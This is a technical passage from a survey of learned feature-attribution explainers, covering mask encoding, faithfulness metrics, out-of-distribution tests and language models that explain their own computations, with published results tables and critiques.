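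Because a shared classifier's parameters are fixed by training on other inputs, it cannot tailor its mask to one input's outcome, but it also cannot adjust to a new type of input. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report using the trained parameters to explain unseen examples, but those examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. DiffMask's tests also stay within one dataset each. Across five random seeds, GraphMask's choices in the question-answering task had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even if the classifiers agreed, they could all be wrong about a new type of input, such as a foreign guarantor when they were trained on domestic ones.

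### What a second run certifies

Training an explainer doesn't guarantee that the features it keeps for a new input are enough to produce the target model's prediction. Running the target model again on the masked input tests whether they are. If the two outputs agree, the kept features together with the baseline suffice for the prediction, even if the input was unfamiliar to the explainer.

An unchanged prediction does not show that the target model made no use of the dropped features. Schlichtkrull and colleagues write that one can faithfully claim that no edges outside the mask influence the prediction, but the comparison does not support a claim that strong. If the applicant has two solvent guarantors and the explainer drops the foreign one, the loan is still approved and the mask passes the test, even though the model counted both. The test catches the error only when the foreign guarantor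 is the only solvent one, because the decision then flips. A mask that keeps every feature also passes, but it doesn't show the user which features mattered.

A complementary test removes the features that the mask keeps. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses both tests as metrics. Sufficiency is the fall in the target model's confidence when only the selected features remain, and a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the selected features are removed, and a large fall is good. In the loan example, removing the domestic guarantor leaves the foreign one, so the model still approves. The comprehensiveness score is zero, so the user learns that the mask has missed something.

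The GraphMask paper reports a related check on whole datasets. In the question-answering task, removing a random quarter of the kept messages lowered accuracy from 58.6% to 55.2%. In a network that labels semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence), removing the same share lowered the F1 score from 86.6% to 83.1%. The kept messages therefore mattered on average, but this check cannot show whether GraphMask dropped other messages that the network used.

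Researchers disagree about how much weight these metrics should carry. Hase and colleagues recommend searching each input for the features with the best scores. When methods were limited to about 1,000 passes through the target model, their parallel local search was the only one that consistently beat random search. They dropped trained explainers from the comparison after one did far worse than the other feature-scoring methods in early experiments. In De Cao and colleagues' view, hindsight bias produces good sufficiency scores, since an explanation that keeps only the answer to the Broncos question scores very well. Comprehensiveness guards against this better because it penalises an explanation that leaves out other evidence the model could use. But neither metric can distinguish a faithful mask from an unfaithful one with the same effect on the output.

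### Explainers that pass on the answer

The second run has a further difficulty: the target model has usually never been trained on inputs with most of their features missing. L2X and INVASE, two earlier mask-learning explainers, avoid this by training a new model, the predictor, to make predictions from masked inputs. They train it together with the selector, the network that chooses the mask. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues write the joint objective as

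$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{x, y}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{selector}(x)} \bigl[ \log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda R(s) \bigr],$$

where $s$ is the set of features kept, $x_s$ is the masked input, $q$ is the predictor and $R$ is a penalty that grows with the number of features. INVASE penalises each feature, while L2X instead fixes the number of features in advance. The class $y$ can be a label in the data or the prediction of a trained target model.

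The predictor receives the values of the kept features and can also detect which features are missing, so training can teach the selector to encode the label in its choice of features and the predictor to decode it. With images of the digits 0 to 9, for example, the selector can identify the digit from the full image and then keep the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1 and so on. The predictor learns to name the digit from the position of the kept pixel, regardless of its brightness. Prediction is perfect with one pixel per image, while selecting pixels that are informative in themselves would require more pixels and predict no better.

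Jethani and colleagues prove that this is optimal for the training objective. The best selector keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each added feature increases the penalty. When the class is uncertain, the selector can also encode probabilities, because $d$ features allow $2^d$ masks and the predictor can attach a different set of class probabilities to each.

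On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image, L2X selected a single pixel from each image. Its predictor then classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, even though no single pixel contains enough information to identify a digit that reliably.

The same freedom lets the selector leave out features that determine which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, patients with chest pain are tested for troponin, a marker of heart injury. When troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging best predicts survival; when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep the imaging results for some patients and the X-ray for others, and drop the troponin value every time, because the choice of test already indicates to the predictor whether troponin was abnormal. A second lemma shows that the joint objective favours omitting such features,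 so a doctor would never learn that the choice of test depended on troponin.

Encoding is especially troublesome on inputs outside the explainer's training distribution. An encoding selector is itself a classifier, and on an unfamiliar scan its prediction may differ from the target model's. The mask then encodes the selector's prediction, which the predictor can reproduce with high confidence, so agreement between selector and predictor doesn't show that the explanation has diverged from the target model.

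DiffMask and GraphMask are less exposed to this problem because they feed the masked input to the frozen target model, which was not trained to decode information from the mask. Of the parts that receive the mask, only the learned baseline can adapt. De Cao and colleagues' experiment with a separate baseline for each input shows how much information the baseline can carry when nothing else constrains it.

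### Judges trained on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train an independent evaluator, EVAL-X. It learns to predict the class from inputs in which each feature has an even chance of being kept. These random masks carry no information about the class, so EVAL-X can only learn to predict from the values of the remaining features. At its optimum, it gives the true probability of each class given any subset of the features.

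REAL-X, their own explainer, builds this into training. Its predictor trains only on randomly masked inputs, and its selector then learns to choose features that work well with that predictor. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly. They compared all four explainers on MNIST and on a set of chest X-rays, about half of which show an enlarged heart. The table gives the accuracy of predictions from the selected features, first with each explainer's own predictor and then with EVAL-X.

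| Explainer | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the digits and 50% on the X-rays. On the X-rays, the three jointly trained explainers lose nearly all their advantage over guessing, which suggests that their predictors had mostly learned to predict labels from which inputs the masks kept. BASE-X does no better than the others, so REAL-X's advantage does not come from its optimiser.

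On three synthetic datasets with a switch feature, REAL-X selected the switch every time, while L2X selected it between 24% and 62% of the time and INVASE between 38% and 47%. However, REAL-X also selected somewhat more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

Two radiologists also ranked the explainers' selections on 50 X-rays and almost always placed REAL-X first. Their ranking measures plausibility, since they judged whether the selected regions would let a doctor make the diagnosis.

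EVAL-X also has a problem with unfamiliar inputs. The random masks used to train it on MNIST keep about 392 of the 784 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. An image with one surviving pixel is about 28 standard deviations below that average, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel cannot identify a digit. For INVASE and BASE-X, however, part of the gap could come from EVAL-X itself. REAL-X also has an advantage, because its selector is trained against a predictor made in the same way as EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave results similar to those of separate models trained on each subset of features, but that comparison is infeasible for all the subsets of 784 pixels.

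### The masked input is unfamiliar too

DiffMask and GraphMask avoid co-trained predictors, but they query the target model on inputs it was not trained for. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a graph network trained only on graphs with many edges per node may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge can then matter only because the network depends on receiving a certain number of messages, so they introduced the learned baseline to replace dropped messages without changing the count.

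Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with a constant colour. A classifier trained on the original photographs had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact images and 0.5% on the altered ones. The same type of network, trained from scratch on altered images, reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the first classifier failed mostly because they looked unlike its training data. Its fall in accuracy greatly overstates the importance of the removed pixels.

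Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete. They argue that a given trained model's output clearly changed because someone replaced the features, and that a model trained to handle masked inputs would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on masked inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on chance factors such as the random starting weights. They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method that replaces the word with a special mask token. Every attribution then compares the model's output on a real word with its output on the mask token, which it learned nothing about in training.

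Hase and colleagues' experiments show that how features are removed matters. In one comparison on sentences from film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered the target model's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than replacing them with the mask token, which supports De Cao and colleagues' distrust of zero vectors. As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the target model on randomly masked copies of its inputs alongside the originals. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

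Explanation scores also changed a great deal. On yes-or-no questions about short passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points once the target model had trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues take this to show that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores, because a mask that produces an extreme output is easier to find when the model has not trained on masked inputs. But the retrained model may also use its inputs differently, and the drop does not show how much each cause contributed. The remedy also requires retraining the target model, so an auditor who has to explain a model already in use cannot apply it.

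A learned baseline only partly answers the objection. Training picks the vector that best preserves the target model's output, but the model may not treat that vector as missing information. Suppose a user applies DiffMask to a text unlike the explainer's training data, and the target model's prediction changes when the text is masked. The mask may have removed something the model relied on, or the combination of an unusual text and a learned baseline may have disturbed the model. The user can't determine which happened from the changed prediction alone.

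### Evaluation by retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned their observation into a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by an attribution method, replaces the highest-ranked ones, trains a new model on the altered images and records how far accuracy falls. A good method should make accuracy fall faster than a random ranking does. In their tests, three common ways of computing attributions from a model's gradients (gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking.

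Retraining removes the shift between training and test images, but it means that accuracy is measured on a new model instead of the target model. The new model has the same architecture, yet it can learn to rely on different features. If two features carry the same information and the attribution method correctly identifies the one the target model used, removing that feature barely lowers accuracy because the new model uses the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop shows when the last copy of the information has gone. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates a method on a whole dataset and cannot assess one explanation of one prediction, which is the assessment that a user with a single unfamiliar input needs.

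The benchmark also fails when an explainer encodes the class in its masks. Jethani and colleagues point out that a model retrained on masked images can learn to infer the class from the masks, as the predictor in L2X does. If the test keeps only the selected pixels, such an explainer will score well. EVAL-X avoids this by using random masks, but Hase and colleagues object that it is also a separate model, so its results may not reflect how the target model works.

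Later work raised further doubts about retraining. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* describes a confounder in tests that remove pixels and proposes ROAD, which replaces the removed pixels with noisy values interpolated from those around them. ROAD needs no retraining and so uses 99% less computation than ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the scores of both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias connected with blurriness. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) report that ROAR's results often contradict the theoretical foundations of the attribution methods it ranks.

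Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) proposed the first general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. The definition is based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if the choice of features still helps to predict the class once their values are known. The one-pixel masks for MNIST meet this definition, because the pixel's position is enough to predict the digit almost perfectly, while its brightness helps little. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model, so it is not confined to selectors trained with their own predictor.

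## Measured errors of attribution explainers on new inputs

Explainers that output scores can be tested more simply than those that output masks, by running the slow method on the same input and comparing the results. Measuring the effect of unfamiliar inputs requires keeping the target model fixed, taking inputs from outside the explainer's training distribution and computing new reference explanations for them. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran one such test in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, on film reviews with an explainer trained on restaurant reviews. Other experiments on new domains, datasets and tasks also change the target model, or compare the explainer's output with something other than reference explanations. All of these experiments need the error on ordinary inputs as a baseline.

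### Held-out inputs from the same dataset

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this error on four datasets. On the two tabular datasets, the target models predict whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult, 12 features) and whether readers share a news article more than 1,400 times (News, 58 features). On the two text datasets, the models classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative and short texts as toxic or harmless (Toxigen). For each dataset, the researchers trained an explainer on 2,000 inputs, with noisy labels from 12 random feature orderings per input, and tested it on 1,000 others. They compared its output with reference attributions from KernelSHAP, which they ran to convergence on the tables and with more than 8,000 evaluations per text.

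The table gives the mean squared error of the explainers' scores. The middle column covers the half of the inputs with the best explanations, according to a separate error predictor. Its values are upper bounds, and subtracting them from the averages gives lower bounds for the other half.

| Dataset | All test inputs | Half with low predicted error | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
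| News | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxigen | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On Adult and Toxigen, the error in the worse half of the inputs is about eight times that in the better half, although all the inputs come from the dataset the explainer trained on. The pizza review in which the explainer marked "Better than" and missed "not amazing" is another high-error input, with a squared error of 0.31, almost three times the Yelp average. The reviewer praised a crispy crust and then called it bland, and "Better than most chain pizza" is one of the compliments. Blending the amortised scores with a sampled explanation of the same review reduced the error to 0.07 and recovered "not amazing".

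Squared errors are hard to interpret alone. An explainer that gave every feature a score of zero would have an error equal to the average squared reference score, so an error of 0.11 could be small on one dataset and mean the explanations are useless on another. Rank correlation is easier to interpret because it is 1 if the explainer and the reference put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On Yelp it was only about 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found inputs with both a high squared error and a high rank correlation, so an explanation can be bad by one measure and good by the other.

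Yang and colleagues explained the same published Yelp classifier, a version of the language model BERT, and obtained a rank correlation of 0.61 on held-out reviews. They had about ten times as many training texts, and each of their labels was an average over 25 orderings instead of 12. On MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, they had fewer training texts and the correlation was 0.42.

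Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the references. Yang and colleagues ran the slow methods on Yelp reviews with five random seeds each. Two runs of KernelSHAP with 200 evaluations had a correlation of only 0.16 and shared, on average, one of their five top-ranked tokens. With 8,000 evaluations, the correlation rose to 0.63. For their references, Yang and colleagues chose to sample 25 orderings, which gave a correlation of 0.84 between runs and took about three minutes per review. If the errors of two runs are independent, a single run's correlation with the true values is roughly the square root of the correlation between the runs. A perfect explainer would then have a correlation of about 0.92 with the references of Yang and colleagues and about 0.79 with KernelSHAP at 8,000 evaluations. The measured correlations of 0.61 and 0.2 are far lower, so most of the shortfall is the explainers'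 own error.

One of the squared errors that Yang and colleagues report is doubtful for the same reason. Two runs of the reference method on Yelp differ by a mean squared error of 0.0066, so even a perfect explainer would differ from one run by about half of that, 0.0033. The reported value for the amortised explainer is 0.0000045, which must be on another scale. Yang and colleagues treat rank correlation as the main measure.

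Yang and colleagues also retrained the explainer on the same data with different seeds. On MNLI, the retrained copies had a correlation of 0.77 with each other but only 0.42 with the reference. Noise in the reference explains little of that gap, so the copies must share many of their errors, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They suggest that an amortised explainer may miss important tokens that are rare in its training data. Every copy trained on that data would tend to miss the same tokens.

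FastSHAP did much worse in their tests, with correlations of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. This version was handicapped, however, because the explainer and the target model together left only enough memory to train on one text at a time, with 32 masks per text. Even then, training took three days.

### From restaurant reviews to film reviews

Yang and colleagues tested a classifier and an explainer, both trained on Yelp reviews, on a new domain: SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They computed references for SST-2 by sampling 25 orderings for the same classifier. The explainer's rank correlation with these references was about 0.50, compared with 0.61 on held-out Yelp reviews.

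The drop of 0.11 probably understates the effect of the shift, because SST-2 is an easier test. Its sentences are short, and Yang and colleagues show that sampled explanations become much more stable as texts get shorter. KernelSHAP with 200 evaluations had a correlation of 0.24 with the references on Yelp, but with only 100 it reached 0.46 on SST-2. The amortised explainer beat KernelSHAP on Yelp even when KernelSHAP used 2,000 evaluations (0.61 against 0.51), but on SST-2 it was only slightly ahead of KernelSHAP with 100. A user who could run a few hundred evaluations per input would therefore have had good reason to use the amortised explainer on Yelp, but hardly any reason except speed to use it on SST-2. The explainer needed 0.017 seconds per sentence and KernelSHAP needed 1.6.

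A second explainer, trained on SST-2 sentences for the same Yelp classifier, would serve as a control to separate the effect of the shift from that of the difference in length. If it reached 0.80, the shift would account for most of the missing accuracy. A result of 0.52 would mean that the classifier's behaviour on film reviews is hard to predict. The lower result is quite possible, since SST-2 is out-of-distribution for the classifier too, and a classifier may use words less regularly on unfamiliar text. Without the control, the 0.50 shows that much of what the explainer learned carries over between two sentiment datasets that share words such as "great" and "terrible". Because 0.50 is an average, the explanations could still be worthless for some group of sentences.

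Yang and colleagues write that the explainer transfers to other domains, so users may not need to train a new one for each domain. They also advise against explaining predictions on out-of-domain data without verification, because the explanations may be unreliable. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and a correlation of 0.50 is more consistent with the second.

### Usefulness for calibration

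In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether amortised scores are useful on a new domain, without comparing them with a reference. They applied the MNLI classifier to MRPC, a dataset for detecting whether two sentences paraphrase each other, and used a small additional model, called a calibrator, to correct its predictions. The calibrator follows a design by Ye and Durrett, and its inputs combine the attribution scores with hand-made templates, for example by summing the scores of words that occur in both sentences. If the scores reflect how the classifier works, they should help the calibrator recognise when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

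Calibrated accuracy was 68.0% with amortised scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP scores from 2,000 evaluations, and 67.3% with a constant in place of every score. Yang and colleagues conclude that the amortised explainer has learned robust scores that generalise to out-of-domain data.

That conclusion is too strong for a gain of 0.7 percentage points over scores that contain no information. The ranking of the methods also counts against it. On MNLI, KernelSHAP with 2,000 evaluations was closer to the reference than the amortised explainer was (0.60 against 0.42), but it was less useful for calibration. Either the amortised explainer is more faithful than KernelSHAP on MRPC, or the calibrator benefits from something other than faithfulness.

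An unfaithful explanation can help a calibrator, because the calibrator only needs scores that predict the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier ignores the word "not" and therefore makes mistakes on negated sentences. A faithful explanation scores "not" at zero, which gives the calibrator no information. An explainer that wrongly gives "not" a high score marks the sentences on which the classifier fails. The calibrator can then learn to lower its confidence in the classifier's predictions on those sentences, which raises accuracy.

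### Faithfulness scores that rise under shift

When reference explanations take too much compute, researchers often use sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead, which need only a few extra runs of the target model. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) examined how these measures behave under distribution shift. The study trained BERT classifiers on six review datasets: SST, IMDB and Yelp for general sentiment, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. It tested each classifier on its own domain and on two others. The five attribution methods it compared compute scores separately for each input from the classifier's attention weights, gradients or activations, so none of them is an amortised explainer. The comparison is still relevant to any study that uses these measures to evaluate amortised explainers.

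In many cases, faithfulness scores rose out of domain, although they were expected to fall. The table shows results for the classifier trained on Yelp, and higher scores are better in every column. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a blank input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Test data | Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, random |
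|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The random columns give the scores when token importance is assigned at random. Random assignment cannot have become more faithful, so the rise in its scores must come from the data and the classifier. DeepLift's advantage over random is 0.04 on all three datasets, so its apparent improvement disappears once the random score is subtracted. Scaled attention's raw score rises by 0.13 on SST, but its advantage over random falls from 0.09 to 0.04. On IMDB, its raw score hardly changes while its advantage grows to 0.16.

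The way the measures are normalised can produce such rises. Let $d_0$ be the fall in the classifier's confidence when a blank text replaces the whole input, $d_{\text{removed}}$ the fall when only the highlighted tokens disappear, and $d_{\text{kept}}$ the fall when only the highlighted tokens remain. When all three are positive, the definitions reduce to

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{d_{\text{removed}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{kept}}}{d_0}.$$

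Suppose the classifier is 98% confident on a familiar review, 70% confident on an unfamiliar one and 50% confident on a blank text. Then $d_0$ is 0.48 for the familiar review and 0.20 for the unfamiliar one. If removing tokens lowers the confidence by 0.05, the explanation scores 0.10 on the familiar review and 0.25 on the unfamiliar one. The same absolute drop makes the explanation look more than twice as good on the unfamiliar review.

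Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting a random baseline next to every score and trusting a method out of domain only if it beats that baseline. Several methods failed this check. With a classifier trained on musical instruments and tested on pantry goods, plain attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and DeepLift 0.25, both below the 0.27 of random importance. Scaled attention reached 0.51 and beat random on every pair of datasets. Beating random shows that a ranking contains some information about the target model, but not how far the ranking is from the Shapley values, so an amortised explainer could pass this check out of domain and still have lost most of its accuracy.

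A changed explanation may also be correct. On the phrase "Work great and sound good", scaled attention gave most weight to "sound good" for the classifiers trained on music products and to "Work great" for the classifier trained on pantry goods. Few grocery reviews mention sound, so the pantry classifier may have relied on other words. An auditor who marked its explanation down for missing "sound good" would be judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

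### Learned extractors in a new domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested HardKuma, which does contain a learned explainer. Like L2X, it trains a selector together with a classifier that receives only the selected tokens. In 9 of 12 out-of-domain tests, its F1 score did not differ significantly from that of a similar network trained on full texts. HardKuma did worse when trained on Yelp, scoring 73.3% on IMDB compared with 84.5% for the full-text network. FRESH instead selects tokens with an existing attribution method and then trains a separate classifier on them. With the better attribution methods, its F1 score did not differ significantly from that of a full-text model in 5 of 12 tests.

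They regard such models as inherently faithful because the classifier receives only the selected tokens, and conclude that HardKuma can be used out of domain and still give faithful explanations. An F1 score cannot support the claim about faithfulness, because joint training lets the extractor encode the class in its choice of tokens. If that code still works on a new domain, the F1 score stays high and the explanation is as misleading as before.

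On SST sentences, an extractor trained on SST kept 56.8% of the tokens, one trained on IMDB 16.8% and one trained on Yelp 14.1%. The extractor trained on Yelp also kept about 11 tokens per text on both Yelp and IMDB, although IMDB reviews are longer. What the extractors learned in training about how much text to keep seems to carry over to texts where it may not fit. However, each extractor has its own classifier, and a classifier trained on Yelp may need fewer words than one trained on SST. Separating these two explanations would require keeping the classifier fixed and varying only the extractor's training data.

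### From synthetic tables to real ones

ExplainerPFN trains only on synthetic tables, so real data is further from its training data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested it on random forests for 11 real datasets. Its correlations with the exact SHAP values ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.443, and three were below 0.2.

ExplainerPFN was compared with small surrogate explainers that were given a few reference explanations from the target model. With ten of these, TabPFN, a pre-trained transformer for tables, beat ExplainerPFN on 7 of the 11 datasets. TabPFN's correlation was 0.962 on one dataset, compared with 0.397 for ExplainerPFN, and 0.531 on ExplainerPFN's worst dataset, compared with 0.098. ExplainerPFN, which was trained on synthetic data and had no reference explanations, did better on the other four. A user can't tell from ExplainerPFN's input which of the two will do better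 on a given dataset. Across datasets, ExplainerPFN's accuracy fell mainly as the number of features grew, and interactions between features mattered less.

These errors have three possible causes: the real tables differ from the synthetic ones, random forests differ from the small neural networks used as target models in training, and predictions alone do not determine the Shapley values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich saw similar trends when they used neural networks as target models for the real tables, which suggests that the type of target model is not the main cause. Their experiments do not separate the effects of the other two.

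In one case study, the target model predicted whether a resident of Alabama had public health insurance from their age, education, income and sex. ExplainerPFN's scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the SHAP values. The two sets of scores agreed closely for education and income taken separately, but for age, ExplainerPFN got the sign right and greatly overstated the size. Its scores would therefore mostly have shown correctly whether a higher income counted for or against coverage, but they could easily have ranked age as the most important factor when it was not. Fonseca and Stoyanovich list this as a general limitation of the explainer, which recovers the directions of effects but misjudges their sizes across features.

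A related model, ShapPFN, did far better after similar training. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) trained it on 256,000 synthetic tables and tested its attributions on 14 real datasets. Using KernelSHAP as the reference, the average rank correlation was 0.954 and the $R^2$ was 0.963. The synthetic tables had two to five features, while several of the real datasets had more, up to about ten. The lowest $R^2$ on any dataset was 0.919.

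ShapPFN, by contrast, explains its own predictions. It computes a score for each feature and adds the scores to a baseline to get its prediction. If an unfamiliar table changes the scores, the prediction changes with them, so the total always matches the prediction. A correct total is not enough, as the arrears example showed. Sena and Azevedo confirm this with a version of the network that has the same additive structure but no training on masked inputs, which had an $R^2$ of 0.179. In the full version, a Shapley loss like FastSHAP's trains the network to keep its scores consistent with its own predictions when features are missing, and this consistency carried over from synthetic to real data.

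Training on synthetic tables does not rule out accurate attributions on real ones, at least with few features. But the result does not extend to a bank's existing credit model. The explainer's output has no effect on that model's predictions, so a mistake on an unfamiliar applicant leaves the explanation inconsistent with the prediction.

### A new task, judged by people

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained an explainer called ExpNet on two of three tasks and tested it on the third. ExpNet is a small network that scores one token at a time from 24 attention weights in BERT's last layer. These weights measure how strongly the token and BERT's summary of the whole text attend to each other in each of 12 attention heads. ExpNet is trained to predict which tokens an annotator would mark as the reason for the label. Mihaila scored its choice of tokens by F1 against the annotations.

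| Test task | ExpNet | Best of 12 existing methods | Random marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |

ExpNet matches the annotations best on all three tasks. But on grammaticality, all 12 existing methods did worse than random marking, and the lower bound of ExpNet's 95% confidence interval is 0.389, just above the random score. Part of ExpNet's advantage also comes from training on annotations, which no other method in the comparison did.

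These scores measure plausibility. For sentiment and grammaticality, the training annotations came mostly from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from examples by people. According to the main text, two people annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified a subset of machine-written annotations. If the appendix is right, part of the score measures agreement with another language model. The target model also changes, since each task has its own BERT classifier, and Mihaila evaluates only correct predictions. This excludes mistakes, where a user may most need to know what the classifier relied on.

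Mihaila defends using human annotations by arguing that measures of faithfulness are unreliable for text, because deleting words produces unfamiliar inputs and a network can compensate for the missing words. Both objections are sound, but they apply to particular ways of measuring faithfulness and do not make agreement with annotators a substitute. SHAP, which queries the classifier directly, had an F1 score of 0.276 on hate speech, lower than marking words at random. Its estimates may have been poor, or the classifier may have relied on words that people did not mark, and the F1 score cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

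## Learned explainers for language models

Some explainers are themselves language models and answer in words. They may predict how the target model's output would change if part of its input were missing, which is close to feature attribution. They may also describe what the target model's hidden states contain, which is a less similar task. In both cases, training shapes only their answers to questions like those in the training data, but they answer other questions just as fluently.

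### Predicting the effect of removing text

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to give three types of explanation:

- A feature description is a phrase, such as "city names", for the inputs that activate a given direction in the target model's hidden states.
- An activation-patching explanation predicts how the output changes when an experimenter replaces a token's hidden states with those from another input.
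- An input-ablation explanation predicts how the output changes when part of the text is missing.

For every training question $q$, an existing procedure $T$ computes the answer from the target model $f$, and the explainer learns to write that answer. Its loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(T(f, q) \mid q)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the computed answer. The training distribution is here a distribution of questions.

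Input ablation is the task closest to feature attribution. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice exam questions and ran the target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the hint. They balanced the data so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. It therefore predicts the effect of a single removal, not a Shapley value. The table shows how often the explainer got both parts right, alongside the results for activation patching.

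| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Input ablation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no explanation training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases. With training, it explained itself much better than Llama did. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its own internals that other models lack.

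For input ablation, a simpler possibility is that the explainer answers the question itself. It starts as a copy of the target model, so its own answer without the hint would often match the target's. Llama would choose a different answer to some questions, so self-explanation would be more accurate, but only because the two copies have the same knowledge.

All the questions have the same format, so the 83.4% is not evidence about other kinds of removal, such as removing a clause from a contract. The explainer also saves little computation here, because testing one removal directly takes one more run of the target model, and the explainer is the same size as that model. It would save more if one explanation replaced many removals. The researchers write that such explanations need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

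### Hidden states unlike those in training

The explainers for feature descriptions were trained on directions from a sparse autoencoder, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then tested the explainers outside their training distribution by asking them to describe whole hidden states and differences between two hidden states, two kinds of input that had not occurred in training.

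Another model reads the description and predicts where in a text the direction will be active. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out dictionary directions | Whole hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
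| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the nearest training direction | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Qwen trails Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points on held-out directions but by 28.6 points on whole hidden states, where it does worse than copying the label of the nearest training direction. Testing only on directions like those in training would have made the two explainers look nearly interchangeable.

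A fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B explains the original model better than Qwen or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does. But its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, does equally well, so the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. Similar hidden states seem to be enough. The 70B model's hidden states have a different size, so it needs a linear projection to take the target model's hidden states as input. Training this projection beforehand to align the two models raised the 70B model's score on whole hidden states from 12.6 to 33.8.

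A language model wrote the reference labels, which were often poor. The researchers inspected 100 descriptions that a judge model had scored at zero against these labels. They blamed the explainer for only about 27% of the failures, and found that the label was wrong or vague in 43.5%.

### Self-explanations on a new task

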